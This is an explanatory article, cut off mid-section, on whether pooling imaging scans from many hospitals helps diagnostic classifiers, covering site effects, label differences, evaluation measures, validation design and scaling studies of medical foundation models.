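# Whether Pooling More Clinical Imaging Data Improves Diagnostic Classifiers When Quality Varies Across Sites

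## Imaging data from many hospitals and how a classifier is judged

A diagnostic image classifier is a computer program that takes a medical scan and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Developers train it on a large set of scans with known diagnoses, and more scans usually make it better. The extra scans mostly come from other hospitals, which have different scanners, patients and diagnostic habits. Researchers disagree about when such scans help.

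Suppose a hospital has 2,000 brain MRI scans from people with suspected stroke, each labelled "stroke" or "no stroke", and wants a classifier for its own emergency department. Several other hospitals offer it 10,000 more. Some of these are blurry because the patient moved. Some are labelled by a different rule, because one of those hospitals counts old, healed strokes while the home hospital counts only fresh ones. Should the hospital train on all 12,000 scans, on some of them, or only on its own?

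### How training works, and why one hospital rarely has enough cases

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations controlled by a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues, 2021) describes how these networks are trained. The network scores a scan, a formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This cycle repeats many times.

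No one gives the network a definition of a stroke, so it can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss. Dinsdale and colleagues point out that if every patient with some disease were scanned on the same machine, a network could identify all of them from the scanner's signature alone. It would then probably flag a healthy person scanned on that machine as having the disease. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

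Training one model on scans from several sites is called pooling, where a site is any hospital, clinic or research centre that contributes scans. Pooling gives the network more examples, but the loss is an average over all the training scans, so the hospital's own patients count for less. If the hospital trains on its own 2,000 scans, its patients make up the whole average. If it adds 10,000 scans from other sites, its patients make up one-sixth, and most of the fitting goes towards patients it will never see, unless the developers weight the scans differently.

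Hospitals consider pooling anyway because they have so few cases. Chytas, Lokhande and Singh (2024) note in *Pooling Image Datasets with Multiple Covariate Shift and Imbalance* that scans cost money, experts have to label them, and a study's entry criteria may exclude most patients. Dinsdale and colleagues compare a well-known brain tumour dataset, which has 369 patients for training, with ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million everyday photographs. The shortage is worse for rare findings. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, counted 12 patients with a fresh bleed in the brain among 775 consecutive patients with suspected stroke at one Danish hospital. At that rate, 2,000 scans would contain about 31 bleeds, and a developer who set aside a fifth of the scans for testing would have about six bleeds to test on.

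Pretraining greatly reduces the number of labelled scans a classifier needs. Developers first train the network on a large archive, often of ordinary photographs, so that its early layers learn to detect edges and textures. They then fine-tune it by adapting the later layers to the diagnosis. Dinsdale and colleagues estimate that this still takes hundreds or thousands of scans from the setting in question.

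### What differs between sites

People tend to use "quality" loosely, for any difference between hospitals' scans. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, found 461 terms for aspects of data quality in 120 publications and sorted them into 15 dimensions. A remedy for one quality problem can be useless or harmful for another, so the hospital needs to separate them, but four categories are enough for its decision.

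Most people associate poor imaging data with image defects. A patient who moves during an MRI scan leaves blurring, ghosting or smearing, a weak signal leaves grainy noise, and coarse resolution can hide a small lesion. Motion affects up to a third of clinical MRI sequences, according to *AI in motion*. Whether a scan counts as defective is partly a matter of opinion. Krag and colleagues recorded motion artefacts in 7.4% of their patients when two readers had to agree, while individual readers flagged 11% to 25%. The odds of a motion artefact rose about 1.6-fold with each decade of age and more than doubled in patients with weak or paralysed limbs, so a hospital's blurry scans come disproportionately from its older and more disabled patients.

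Two sharp scans can also differ because they came from different machines. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a model trained on research scans from a high-field 3-tesla scanner and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. They call this acquisition shift. It is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A site effect is a difference between sites' images that comes from equipment or procedure rather than disease.

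Classifiers can detect differences between sites that people can't easily see in the scans. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) used brain scans of 592 people presumed healthy, half from Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study of ageing, and half from UK Biobank, a very large British health study. The two halves matched in age and sex, and both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with similar settings. The researchers also removed the skull from the images, evened out the brightness and aligned every brain to a common template. The remaining differences were not obvious to the eye, but a standard classifier still identified which study a scan came from with up to 98.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

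They then trained a classifier to tell men from women. With the sexes balanced across the two studies and every brain scaled to the same overall size, accuracy was 79.7%. When all the women came from Cam-CAN and all the men from UK Biobank, accuracy rose to 99.0%, because the scanner now identified the sex. A classifier trained only on UK Biobank and tested on Cam-CAN was 62.2% accurate. This was a small experiment with an older type of classifier, but the site signal has proved robust. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, told six sites apart with a score of 0.95 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect), using brain scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks and no neural network. Chest X-rays carry hospital-specific signal too. The usual response is harmonisation, meaning statistical or learned adjustment that removes site effects while trying to keep the disease signal.

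Label reliability has little to do with how the image looks. Labels can be wrong by accident, as when a tired reader ticks the wrong box, or they can differ by policy, as when one hospital counts old strokes and others don't. Accidental errors partly cancel out over many scans, but a different policy shifts the labels of every borderline scan from that site in the same direction, so the network is trained on contradictory labels for similar scans. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them. They also observe that when a label comes from reading the image, as most radiology labels do, the model learns to copy that reading process rather than the underlying truth.

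Finally, patients differ between hospitals in both disease and age. A specialist stroke centre receives people whom an ambulance crew already suspects of having a stroke, while a general hospital also scans many people with dizziness or headache. The prevalence of stroke, the share of patients who have it, may therefore be several times higher at the stroke centre. UK Biobank covers people from 45 to 85, and Dinsdale and colleagues warn that a model built on it is unlikely to work well on much younger patients. These differences matter even when the scans have no faults, because the other hospitals' patients may not closely resemble the target population, the patients and scanners on which the hospital will use the classifier.

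### Four measures on one invented table

Whether added scans improve a classifier depends partly on the performance measure. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a classifier gives each of 400 test patients from two hospitals a high, medium or low score. Doctors treat a high or medium score as a prediction of stroke.

| Invented results | Patients | High | Medium | Low | Correct calls |
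|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, stroke | 80 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 72 (90%) |
| Hospital A, no stroke | 120 | 6 | 18 | 96 | 96 (80%) |
| Hospital B, stroke | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 (40%) |
| Hospital B, no stroke | 180 | 4 | 2 | 174 | 174 (97%) |
| All patients | 400 | 74 | 36 | 290 | 350 (87.5%) |

Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct, here 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. It is the easiest measure to understand but a poor one for comparing hospitals. Accuracy is 84% at Hospital A and 91% at Hospital B, yet the classifier misses 12 of the 20 strokes at Hospital B. A program that called every patient there stroke-free would be 90% accurate. Accuracy also changes with prevalence, even when the classifier stays the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) treats this as a widespread threat in medical imaging because accuracy is among the most common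 measures in the field.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, here 270 of 300. The average of 80% and 90% is 85%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) lists several drawbacks, including that quite different classifiers can have the same balanced accuracy. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would also score 85%, but a stroke doctor would not regard the two as interchangeable.

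Unlike both of these measures, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where doctors draw the line between "stroke" and "no stroke". It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table holds 100 × 300 = 30,000 such pairs. The stroke patient has the higher score in 22,880 of them, and the 6,360 ties count half, which gives an AUC of 0.87. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends the AUC for comparisons across datasets because it does not depend on prevalence. But Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though doctors using those probabilities would then treat nobody as high-risk.

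Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. A group is usually a combination of a label and another attribute, as in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), and here that attribute is the hospital. The worst group is Hospital B's stroke patients, at 40%, a weakness the earlier figures barely showed. But this group has only 20 patients, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20% to 60%, and an evaluator should not read much into a change of a few points.

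A pooled AUC can also hide differences between hospitals. The combined AUC is 0.87, but it is 0.90 at Hospital A and only 0.68 at Hospital B. Worse, a program that looked only at the hospital, and gave every Hospital A patient a higher score than every Hospital B patient, would have a pooled AUC of 0.70 on this table because 80 of the 100 strokes were at Hospital A. Within either hospital, it would do no better than guessing.

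### Which patients go into the test

Developers normally split their data into a training set, a validation set for checking progress, and a test set that they don't use until the end. With little data, a single test set is small and its result can vary a lot by chance. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. It divides the scans into equal parts, commonly 3, 5 or 10, trains on all but one, and tests on the one left out. It repeats this until each part has been used for testing, then averages the results.

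Suppose the hospital pools all 12,000 scans and runs cross-validation with a random split. Every part will contain scans from every site, so each round tests the model on hospitals it has already seen. The resulting estimate is good enough for new patients at those hospitals, but *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) explains that it is likely to be too high for a new hospital. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) argue that the split has to match whatever will be new when the model goes into use, whether that is a patient, a scanner or a hospital. They argue that repeating cross-validation with a mismatched split makes the estimate more stable but does not correct it.

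Leave-one-site-out testing applies that rule to hospitals by training on all sites but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until each site has been left out once. For a claim about new hospitals, 12,000 scans from six sites amount to only six independent units, so the performance estimate is very uncertain. The estimate also tends to be too low, because each round trains on one fewer site than the final model will. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a different place, period or setting where doctors might use it, which is a more direct check when such data exist.

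The right test design depends on where the classifier will be used. A company that wants to sell its classifier to hospitals across a country needs to know how well it works at hospitals that contributed no training data. The hospital in the example needs to know how well the classifier will work on its own future patients, so its best test set is its own recent scans, carefully labeled and kept out of training. If the classifier trained on 12,000 scans beats the one trained on 2,000 on that test set, the outside scans helped.

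A learning curve shows how much a classifier could gain from more data of the same kind. The developer trains models on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 scans and plots each model's AUC on the same test patients. Such curves typically rise steeply and then flatten; in the literature that Schwabe and colleagues reviewed, more data improved performance, but by less and less. If a hospital's curve is still rising at 2,000 scans, the hospital has a good reason to look for more. However, the developer cannot use the curve to predict the effect of adding the 10,000 outside scans, because they differ from the hospital's own.

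Researchers disagree about what the hospital should do. Some would pool everything because they think the number and variety of scans outweigh the flaws in individual ones. Others would choose among the sites, since data from a hospital that differs too much from the target population can make the model worse. And some say that when accuracy drops after pooling, the earlier figure was often too high because the test scans let the model use the same shortcuts it had learned in training, and the model itself has not become worse.

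## The case for pooling all available scans

Supporters of pooling would advise the hospital with 2,000 scans to train on all 12,000 available, including the blurry and inconsistently labelled ones. They would argue that a hospital that waits for clean, matching data will usually end up with too little of it.

### How different can the other hospitals be?

A classifier trained on a small sample partly learns chance patterns in that sample. If several of the hospital's stroke patients happened to have large ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, the classifier might treat large ventricles as a sign of stroke. Statisticians call this estimation error, and it shrinks as the sample grows, even when the added scans come from other hospitals. But those scans add another error if they look systematically different from the hospital's own.

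A simple calculation shows when the trade pays off. Suppose the hospital only wants to estimate one number, the average brightness of a fresh bleed on its own scanner. With n cases of its own, the expected squared error of its average is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of brightness between patients. Other hospitals offer m more cases, but bleeds look brighter on their scanners by a fixed amount b. If the hospital pools, the random part of the squared error falls to σ²/(n + m). A systematic error also appears, equal to b times the outside cases' share of the pool, m/(n + m). Pooling gives the smaller total error when

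b² < σ² (1/n + 1/m)

The right-hand side is the square of the gap that chance alone would typically produce between the two groups' averages. So pooling helps as long as the real difference between the hospitals is smaller than that gap.

With 2,000 cases at the hospital and 10,000 from outside, pooling helps only if b is below about 2.4% of σ. Fresh bleeds are much rarer. At the rate Krag and colleagues found in Denmark, the hospital would have about 31 of them and the outside scans about 155. Pooling would then help for any b up to about 20% of σ, so the statistical argument for pooling is much stronger for rare findings than for common ones.

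The hospital can also pool partially, by giving outside cases less weight. In this example the best weight for them is always above zero, although it becomes tiny when the hospitals differ a lot. For the bleeds at the break-even point, plain pooling gains nothing and the outside cases make up 83% of the average. Cutting their weight to 42% would reduce the expected squared error by 42%. Because the hospital doesn't know b, it would have to try several weights and compare them on its own validation scans.

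A neural network estimates far more than one number, so its estimation error is larger at any given sample size. This favours pooling, but having more to estimate also lets differences between hospitals affect the result in ways that nobody has measured. A network doesn't have to average across hospitals as this calculation does, though. It can usually detect which site a scan came from, so it could learn that bleeds look brighter at one site and adjust for that. It can also use the site itself to predict the diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues found with a pneumonia model trained on pooled X-rays.

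### Varied scanners and uneven scans

Scans from other hospitals also add variety. A network trained at one hospital can use any quirk of that hospital's scanner that happens to correlate with the diagnosis. If it trains on equal numbers of scans from ten hospitals, a quirk of one scanner helps with only a tenth of the cases, while a real sign of disease helps with all of them, so training favours the real sign. This argument assumes that the hospitals have similar shares of sick patients. If one of them is a specialist stroke centre, features that identify its scans help predict the diagnosis, as the scanner did in Glocker and colleagues' experiment with men and women.

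People who favour pooling also point out that the classifier will have to read bad scans once it is in use. Blurry scans come disproportionately from older and more disabled patients, so training only on sharp ones leaves few examples of the patients most likely to have had a stroke. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* that models should learn from routine care with little or no curation, because that is how they come to cover the unusual cases that matter clinically. This argument is most convincing when the training scans vary in quality in the same way as the scans in the target population. If the home hospital's main problem is patient movement, grainy scans from another hospital's old machine won't help much.

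### Schizophrenia, lithium and autism

Schizophrenia researchers tested the variety argument directly using functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity, from 191 people with schizophrenia and 191 healthy controls at six sites. Each site contributed between 34 and 84 people, half of them patients. What people did in the scanner varied by site, from resting to memory tasks. For each person, the researchers calculated how closely activity in each pair of 64 brain regions rose and fell together, and they gave the resulting 2,016 connection strengths to a standard classifier. They trained it on every combination of one to five sites, then tested it both on new people from the training sites and on people from the sites left out.

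A classifier trained on one site did much worse at other sites than at its own. Adding training sites narrowed the gap, and with five the researchers could no longer detect a difference (p = 0.56). Accuracy rose by almost 10% at unseen sites and by much less at the training sites. Differences between sites remained strong enough for another classifier to tell the scanning sites apart with 84% accuracy.

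This is good evidence that variety helps a classifier at new hospitals, although five sites also supply about five times as many people as one. The researchers argue that the larger sample alone can't explain the result, since the gain was larger at unseen sites than at familiar ones. Varying the number of sites while keeping the number of people fixed would have tested this more directly. The design also favoured pooling, because every site had as many patients as controls, so recognising the site could not improve the classifier's accuracy. Even so, the highest accuracy was below 70%, too low for clinical use. The hospital in the example plans to use its classifier on its own patients, so the smaller gain at familiar sites is the one that applies to it.

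Pooling can also fail, as it did in a study of bipolar disorder that used genetic data rather than scans. In *Prediction of lithium response using genomic data*, Stone, Nunes and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which patients would respond to lithium, a standard treatment. They used 47,465 genetic variants from each of 2,210 patients at 14 sites. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. The pooled model scored 0.02, indistinguishable from chance. Models trained and tested within a single site did better in Halifax (0.15) and Würzburg (0.20).

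Scanners did not affect this result, but labels may have. Some sites had followed their patients over time, while others had judged response retrospectively or from a single assessment. When Stone and colleagues pooled only the five sites that had followed patients over time, which had 872 patients, or about 40% of the data, kappa rose to 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The two single-site successes are weaker evidence against pooling than they look, because the other twelve sites did no better than chance on their own and the Würzburg model identified only about 4 of the 30 patients there who responded.

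*Ensemble classification of autism spectrum disorder using structural magnetic resonance imaging features* (Zhang-James, Buitelaar and colleagues, 2021) is more useful for judging how many cases a model needs. The study used brain MRI data that the ENIGMA research consortium gathered from 3,671 people, about half of them autistic, at 56 sites. Each scan was reduced to 155 measurements of the brain's volume, thickness and surface area. The researchers trained eight kinds of classifier and combined their outputs. On people held out from the same sites, the combined model reached an AUC of 0.62 (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.68).

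The learning curve compares the AUC on the training cases with the AUC on cases left out of training. When the training set is small, the training AUC is typically much higher because the model has partly memorised its examples. The two AUCs converged at a minimum of roughly 2,500 training cases. An average site in the consortium contributed about 66 people, so a model like this needed dozens of sites to reach that number, and even the small ones were worth including.

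But once the two curves have met, more cases of the same kind do little to improve the model, and Zhang-James and colleagues expected no real benefit from adding them. Pooling had brought this model to the limit of its performance, which was low. They thought that raising the limit would take different information, such as functional scans or the raw images in place of the 155 measurements. But networks that work on raw images need far more data, which is another reason to pool.

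### Pretraining without labels

All of these classifiers needed a label for every person, and differences between hospitals are hardest to correct in the labels. Developers can postpone this problem with self-supervised learning, in which they pretrain a model on unlabelled scans using tasks built from the scans, so the answers are already in the data.

For training, Kondepudi and colleagues divided each MRI or CT volume into small blocks and hid about 85% of them. One network, the student, converts the visible blocks into lists of numbers that summarise them. A second network uses these summaries to predict the summaries of the hidden blocks. A third network, the teacher, processes the whole scan and supplies the correct summaries. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so it needs no training of its own. Training adjusts the first two networks to reduce the distance between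 the predicted summaries and the teacher's.

To predict a hidden region of a scan from its surroundings, the student has to learn brain anatomy and how disease changes it. The developers then freeze the student and train a small classifier on its summaries of labelled scans. One popular alternative is to take two different crops of the same scan, alter their contrast or blur them, and train the network to give matching outputs for both.

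This kind of training should tolerate uneven data. A hospital that counts old strokes and one that doesn't can contribute to the same archive, because the loss doesn't use their labels. A scan with some motion blur still shows a skull, two hemispheres and a brainstem in the usual places. Random grain is unpredictable, so a network that predicts summaries gains little from representing it. According to the trade outlet DOTmed, the developers of BrainIAC, another model pretrained on unlabelled brain MRI, say their approach helps with differences in scanning protocols between institutions.

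However, training without labels doesn't remove the site signal. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* that their pretrained network's summaries still separated scans by manufacturer and slice thickness, although classifiers built on those summaries performed about equally well across protocols. Labelling differences also return if developers fine-tune the network for a diagnosis using labels from several hospitals.

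### Results from hospital archives

Zhu and colleagues pretrained a network on 361,663 head CT scans from NYU Langone, a group of hospitals in New York, and then fine-tuned it to detect ten conditions, including several kinds of bleeding, tumours and dementia. Its average AUC on NYU Langone patients was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the same network trained only on the labelled scans. On a public collection of scans from other hospitals in North America and Brazil, using labelled scans from that collection for training, the average AUC was 0.92 with pretraining and 0.82 without it.

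Zhu and colleagues also repeated the pretraining with 10% and 30% of the scans, or about 36,000 and 108,000. More pretraining data improved results on the downstream tasks with both label-free methods they tried. The exception was CQ500, a small public collection from India, where performance barely changed between 10% and 30% and then jumped at 100%. They take the jump as a sign that scale is crucial for small datasets, but with only three pretraining sizes and 236 test scans, it could also be partly noise.

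Another result from the same study complicates the case for pooling labelled scans. With 256 positive and 256 negative examples of a condition, the pretrained network performed nearly as well as it did with all the labelled data, which in the public collection was at least 16 times as much. For bleeding into the ventricles, eight positive and eight negative examples were enough for an AUC above 0.90. If a network pretrained on scans from elsewhere needs so few labelled ones, the hospital's own 2,000 may be enough for common conditions. The 10,000 outside scans would then be most useful for pretraining without labels, or as a source of rare cases.

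Researchers at the University of Michigan have taken the archive approach furthest, with three models. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026) introduced Prima, trained on over 220,000 MRI studies (a study is one visit's set of scans). Kondepudi and colleagues then built NeuroVFM (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) from 566,915 MRI and CT studies collected over two decades, with no quality filter beyond removing corrupted and non-image files. The third model, Neuro-VL (2026), used 911,506 studies.

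Kondepudi and colleagues tested NeuroVFM on everyone who had a head or neck scan at Michigan in the following year, more than 50,000 scans in all. NeuroVFM's average AUC was 0.927 across 82 diagnoses on CT and 0.925 across 74 diagnoses on MRI. It beat DINOv3, a network pretrained on 1.7 billion ordinary images, and BiomedCLIP, pretrained on 15 million captioned images from medical papers. It also beat a model trained on the same Michigan archive using radiology reports.

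None of these rivals had trained on a curated collection of research brain scans. Such collections are much smaller. Neuro-SimCLR, for example, trained on 44,958 scans from 11 public datasets (*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, 2026). NeuroVFM's results are therefore strong evidence that training on hospital scans prepares a model to read hospital scans better than training on internet images does, but they do not compare routine scans with carefully selected ones. NeuroVFM also still needs broader validation at other health systems (Sidharthan, *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans*, 2026).

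Kondepudi and colleagues also report that performance rose steadily with the share of the archive used for pretraining. Across diagnoses, performance increased by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in positive training examples, over at least four orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off. Supporters of pooling could cite this as proof that rare diagnoses only need more cases.

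The curve compares different diagnoses, though, and it uses the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. F1 depends heavily on prevalence. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 0.64 when a tenth of patients have the condition and 0.15 when a hundredth do. Common diagnoses have more training examples and also higher prevalence in the test set, so part of the slope would appear even if extra examples didn't improve the classifier. A curve showing how performance on one diagnosis changes as the classifier trains on more cases of it would be better evidence.

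Neuro-VL answers questions about scans and writes reports. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, tested it on 17 combinations of task and dataset, including public data from 21 countries. On average it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points, Google's open model Gemma 4 by 16.9 and NeuroVFM by 23.0. These margins are large, and the public datasets make it unlikely that the model only learned patterns specific to Michigan's data. But Neuro-VL learned from radiology reports, so it is not an example of label-free training. It also differs from NeuroVFM in architecture and intended task. NeuroVFM can't answer questions directly, so GPT-5.4 answered them from its written findings. The 23-point gap therefore can't be attributed to the extra 340,000 studies.

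Another model's performance suggests that scale matters less than the Michigan results imply. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) presents Neuro-JEPA, which was pretrained on about 1.55 million MRI sequences, less than a third of NeuroVFM's training data. Neuro-JEPA outperformed NeuroVFM by a large margin across three health systems and twelve public cohorts, and its developers credit the training method more than the amount of data.

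Michigan and NYU Langone each supplied their own archive. Such an archive can include many scanners and decades of changing equipment, but its patients come through one referral network and much the same group of radiologists writes the reports. Training on more of it tests the effect of scale, but not the effect of adding scans from institutions with different patients and rules.

Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) come closer to real pooling in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, which uses functional MRI recordings from more than 200 source datasets. They pretrained networks on six nested sets, from 2,585 to 63,401 recordings, and tested them on 12 tasks that included detecting autism, Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease. More data generally helped, and it helped large networks more than small ones, so a developer who pools data but keeps a small network may see little benefit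 and wrongly blame the data. When they held computation fixed, adding data improved performance on more tasks than enlarging the network did.

However, all six sets drew on the same 200-odd sources in the same proportions. The experiment shows that adding more people from a fixed mixture of sources helps, but a hospital that adds a new source changes the mixture.

### Local scans against open models at the Mayo Clinic

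The most detailed scaling curves come from chest X-rays, and they give some support for preferring local data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, a collaboration between Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining two openly available networks on Mayo's own X-rays. RAD-DINO had learned from about 840,000 chest X-rays without labels or text. MedImageInsight (MI2) had learned to match images with reports and labels, using about 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million other medical images. The researchers trained each network on nested sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million Mayo images, then froze it and trained a classifier on top.

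They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged patients have the condition as the classifier's sensitivity varies. Higher is better, and unlike AUC, it falls when a condition is rare. On some tasks, 30,000 Mayo images were enough for MI2 to outperform its original version, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. The table shows the results for the full 3.5 million.

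| AUPRC, in % | MI2, original | MI2 after 3.5 million Mayo images | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO after 3.5 million Mayo images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo X-rays, average over findings | 50.3 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| Mayo X-rays, collapsed lung | 76.8 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| Mayo X-rays, rib fracture | 45.1 | 51.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| VinDr, a public dataset, average over findings | 52.0 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 57.7 |

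For the Mayo findings, Ilse and colleagues fitted a power law, AUPRC = αxᵏ, where x is the number of pretraining images. The exponent k was 0.012 for MI2 and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Ten times as many images therefore multiplies MI2's score by about 1.028, for example from 50% to 51.4%, and RAD-DINO's by about 1.009. On a logarithmic axis these lines are straight and never flatten, but each equal improvement takes more images than the last. Going from 30,000 images to 300,000 takes 270,000 more, and the next equal improvement takes another 2.7 million.

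On other tasks, performance levelled off or fell as the training set grew. In recognising tubes and lines, such as feeding tubes and catheters, MI2 levelled off sooner than RAD-DINO. With added labels for which tubes were present, MI2 beat its original version at around 50,000 images instead of 100,000. In writing radiology reports, neither network beat its original version until it had trained on at least a million Mayo images. On VinDr, RAD-DINO's score fell as the Mayo training set grew, so extra scans from one institution can make a model worse for patients elsewhere. Ilse and colleagues suggest that the original network happened to suit VinDr better and that the new training overwrote some of what it had learned.

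Both networks had already trained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays before they processed any from this archive, and in the main test the classifier on top trained on about 1.5 million labelled Mayo X-rays. The figure of 30,000 is therefore not the number of scans a hospital needs without anyone else's data. The experiment supports starting from a model built on other institutions' scans and then adapting it locally. The hospital in the example has 2,000 scans, a fifteenth of the smallest set that Ilse and colleagues tried.

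## The case for choosing which sites to add

Researchers who favor choosing among sites accept much of the case for pooling, including that a hospital with about 31 bleeds needs more cases and that varied scanners help a classifier cope with unfamiliar ones. They object to adding every available scan by default. Each new site helps by adding data but hurts to the extent that it differs from the target population, and the harm can outweigh the benefit. The problem takes its name from *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024).

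### Bias and noise

In the earlier bleed example, pooling n home cases with m outside cases helps only if the brightness offset b satisfies b² < σ²(1/n + 1/m). With 100 home cases and 900 outside cases, the offset must be below 0.105σ. With 1,000 and 9,000, the same proportions, it must be below 0.033σ.

If the true offset is 0.04σ, pooling cuts the smaller hospital's expected squared error by 77%, but pooling the same kind of data raises the larger hospital's by 40%. Chance error shrinks as cases accumulate but the offset does not, so pooling helps a hospital that already has plenty of data only if the mismatch is smaller.

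Careful weighting prevents the loss, but the outside cases may still add little. With the best possible weight, m outside cases are equivalent to 1/(b²/σ² + 1/m) home cases. At an offset of b = 0.04σ, 10,000 outside cases are equivalent to about 590 home cases, and no number of outside cases is equivalent to more than 625. An extra 590 cases would help a hospital that has 100 a great deal but make almost no difference to one that has 20,000.

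Intensive-care records follow roughly this pattern. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) estimates how many local patients outside data is worth for predicting kidney injury, circulatory failure and two blood measurements. For five of the databases, the outside data was worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and it added nothing once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For a database of children in intensive care, it was worth only about 100 local patients in predicting the blood measurements.

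Random errors behave differently. Suppose the outside cases are right on average but k times as variable, perhaps because the scans are grainy. If the hospital pools them with equal weight, the expected squared error is σ²(n + km)/(n + m)², which is worse than using the home cases alone only when

k > 2 + m/n

With 2,000 home scans and 10,000 outside scans, adding the outside scans does harm only if their variance is more than seven times that of the home scans, and then only because the hospital weights all scans equally. If it instead gives each outside scan a weight of 1/k, where k is the ratio of outside to home variance, the 10,000 scans provide as much information as 10,000/k home scans, or about 1,430 at k = 7, and they always help.

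Random noise averages out but systematic error does not, so the hospital should worry less about a site with grainy scans than about one that counts old strokes as strokes. Some defects can cause both kinds of error. Motion blur is more common in older and more disabled patients, so a site's blurry scans can add systematic error as well as noise.

Survey statisticians have the same problem. Shen and colleagues cite Xiao-Li Meng's 2018 analysis of polling, in which the useful size of a sample depends on the correlation between people's answers and their willingness to respond. By his formula, if 1% of a country's 200 million adults respond and that correlation is only 0.005, the two million responses are no more informative than a random sample of about 400 people.

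### A bound for classifiers

Classifiers are harder to analyse than averages, but a well-known theorem has a similar structure. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010. For any classifier h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate on the target population, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source, the population that supplied the training data. The distance d depends on the kind of classifier the developer is using. Any two classifiers of that kind disagree with each other at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier of that kind can reach.

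Let h* be the classifier whose source and target errors sum to λ. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ.

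If a classifier is wrong on 5% of the source data, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, its error on the target is at most 18%. More training scans lower the source error, scanner differences raise d, and conflicting label rules raise λ. If one hospital counts old strokes as positive and another doesn't, no classifier can match both hospitals' labels, so λ stays high however well the images are harmonised.

A second theorem by the same researchers bounds the error of a classifier trained on a weighted mixture of target and source data. One part of the bound shrinks as the total number of cases grows. The other part is proportional to the weight on the source data and, like the offset in the bleed example, doesn't shrink with more cases.

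The bound is a weaker reason to avoid distant sites than it appears to be, though people often cite it as one. It sets an upper limit on the error, and adding a site can raise that limit while the actual error falls. For flexible classifiers, the limit can also be too high to be useful. Glocker and colleagues' classifier could tell Cam-CAN scans from UK Biobank scans with up to 98.8% accuracy. The existence of such a classifier is enough to put ½d at about 0.98, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Estimating λ also requires labelled scans from the target.

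### Twelve intensive-care hospitals

Shen and colleagues applied this reasoning to adding a site. As a hospital adds sites one after another, its training set becomes a mixture of them. For a broad family of distance measures, including Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mixture's distance from the target is at most the weighted average of the sites' own distances. Their lemma shows that a new site moves the training set further from the target if the site is further from the target than the enlarged mixture is, by a margin that depends on how far the mixture's distance falls below that weighted average. The lemma covers only the mismatch between the training set and the target, so it doesn't show whether the extra cases make up for it.

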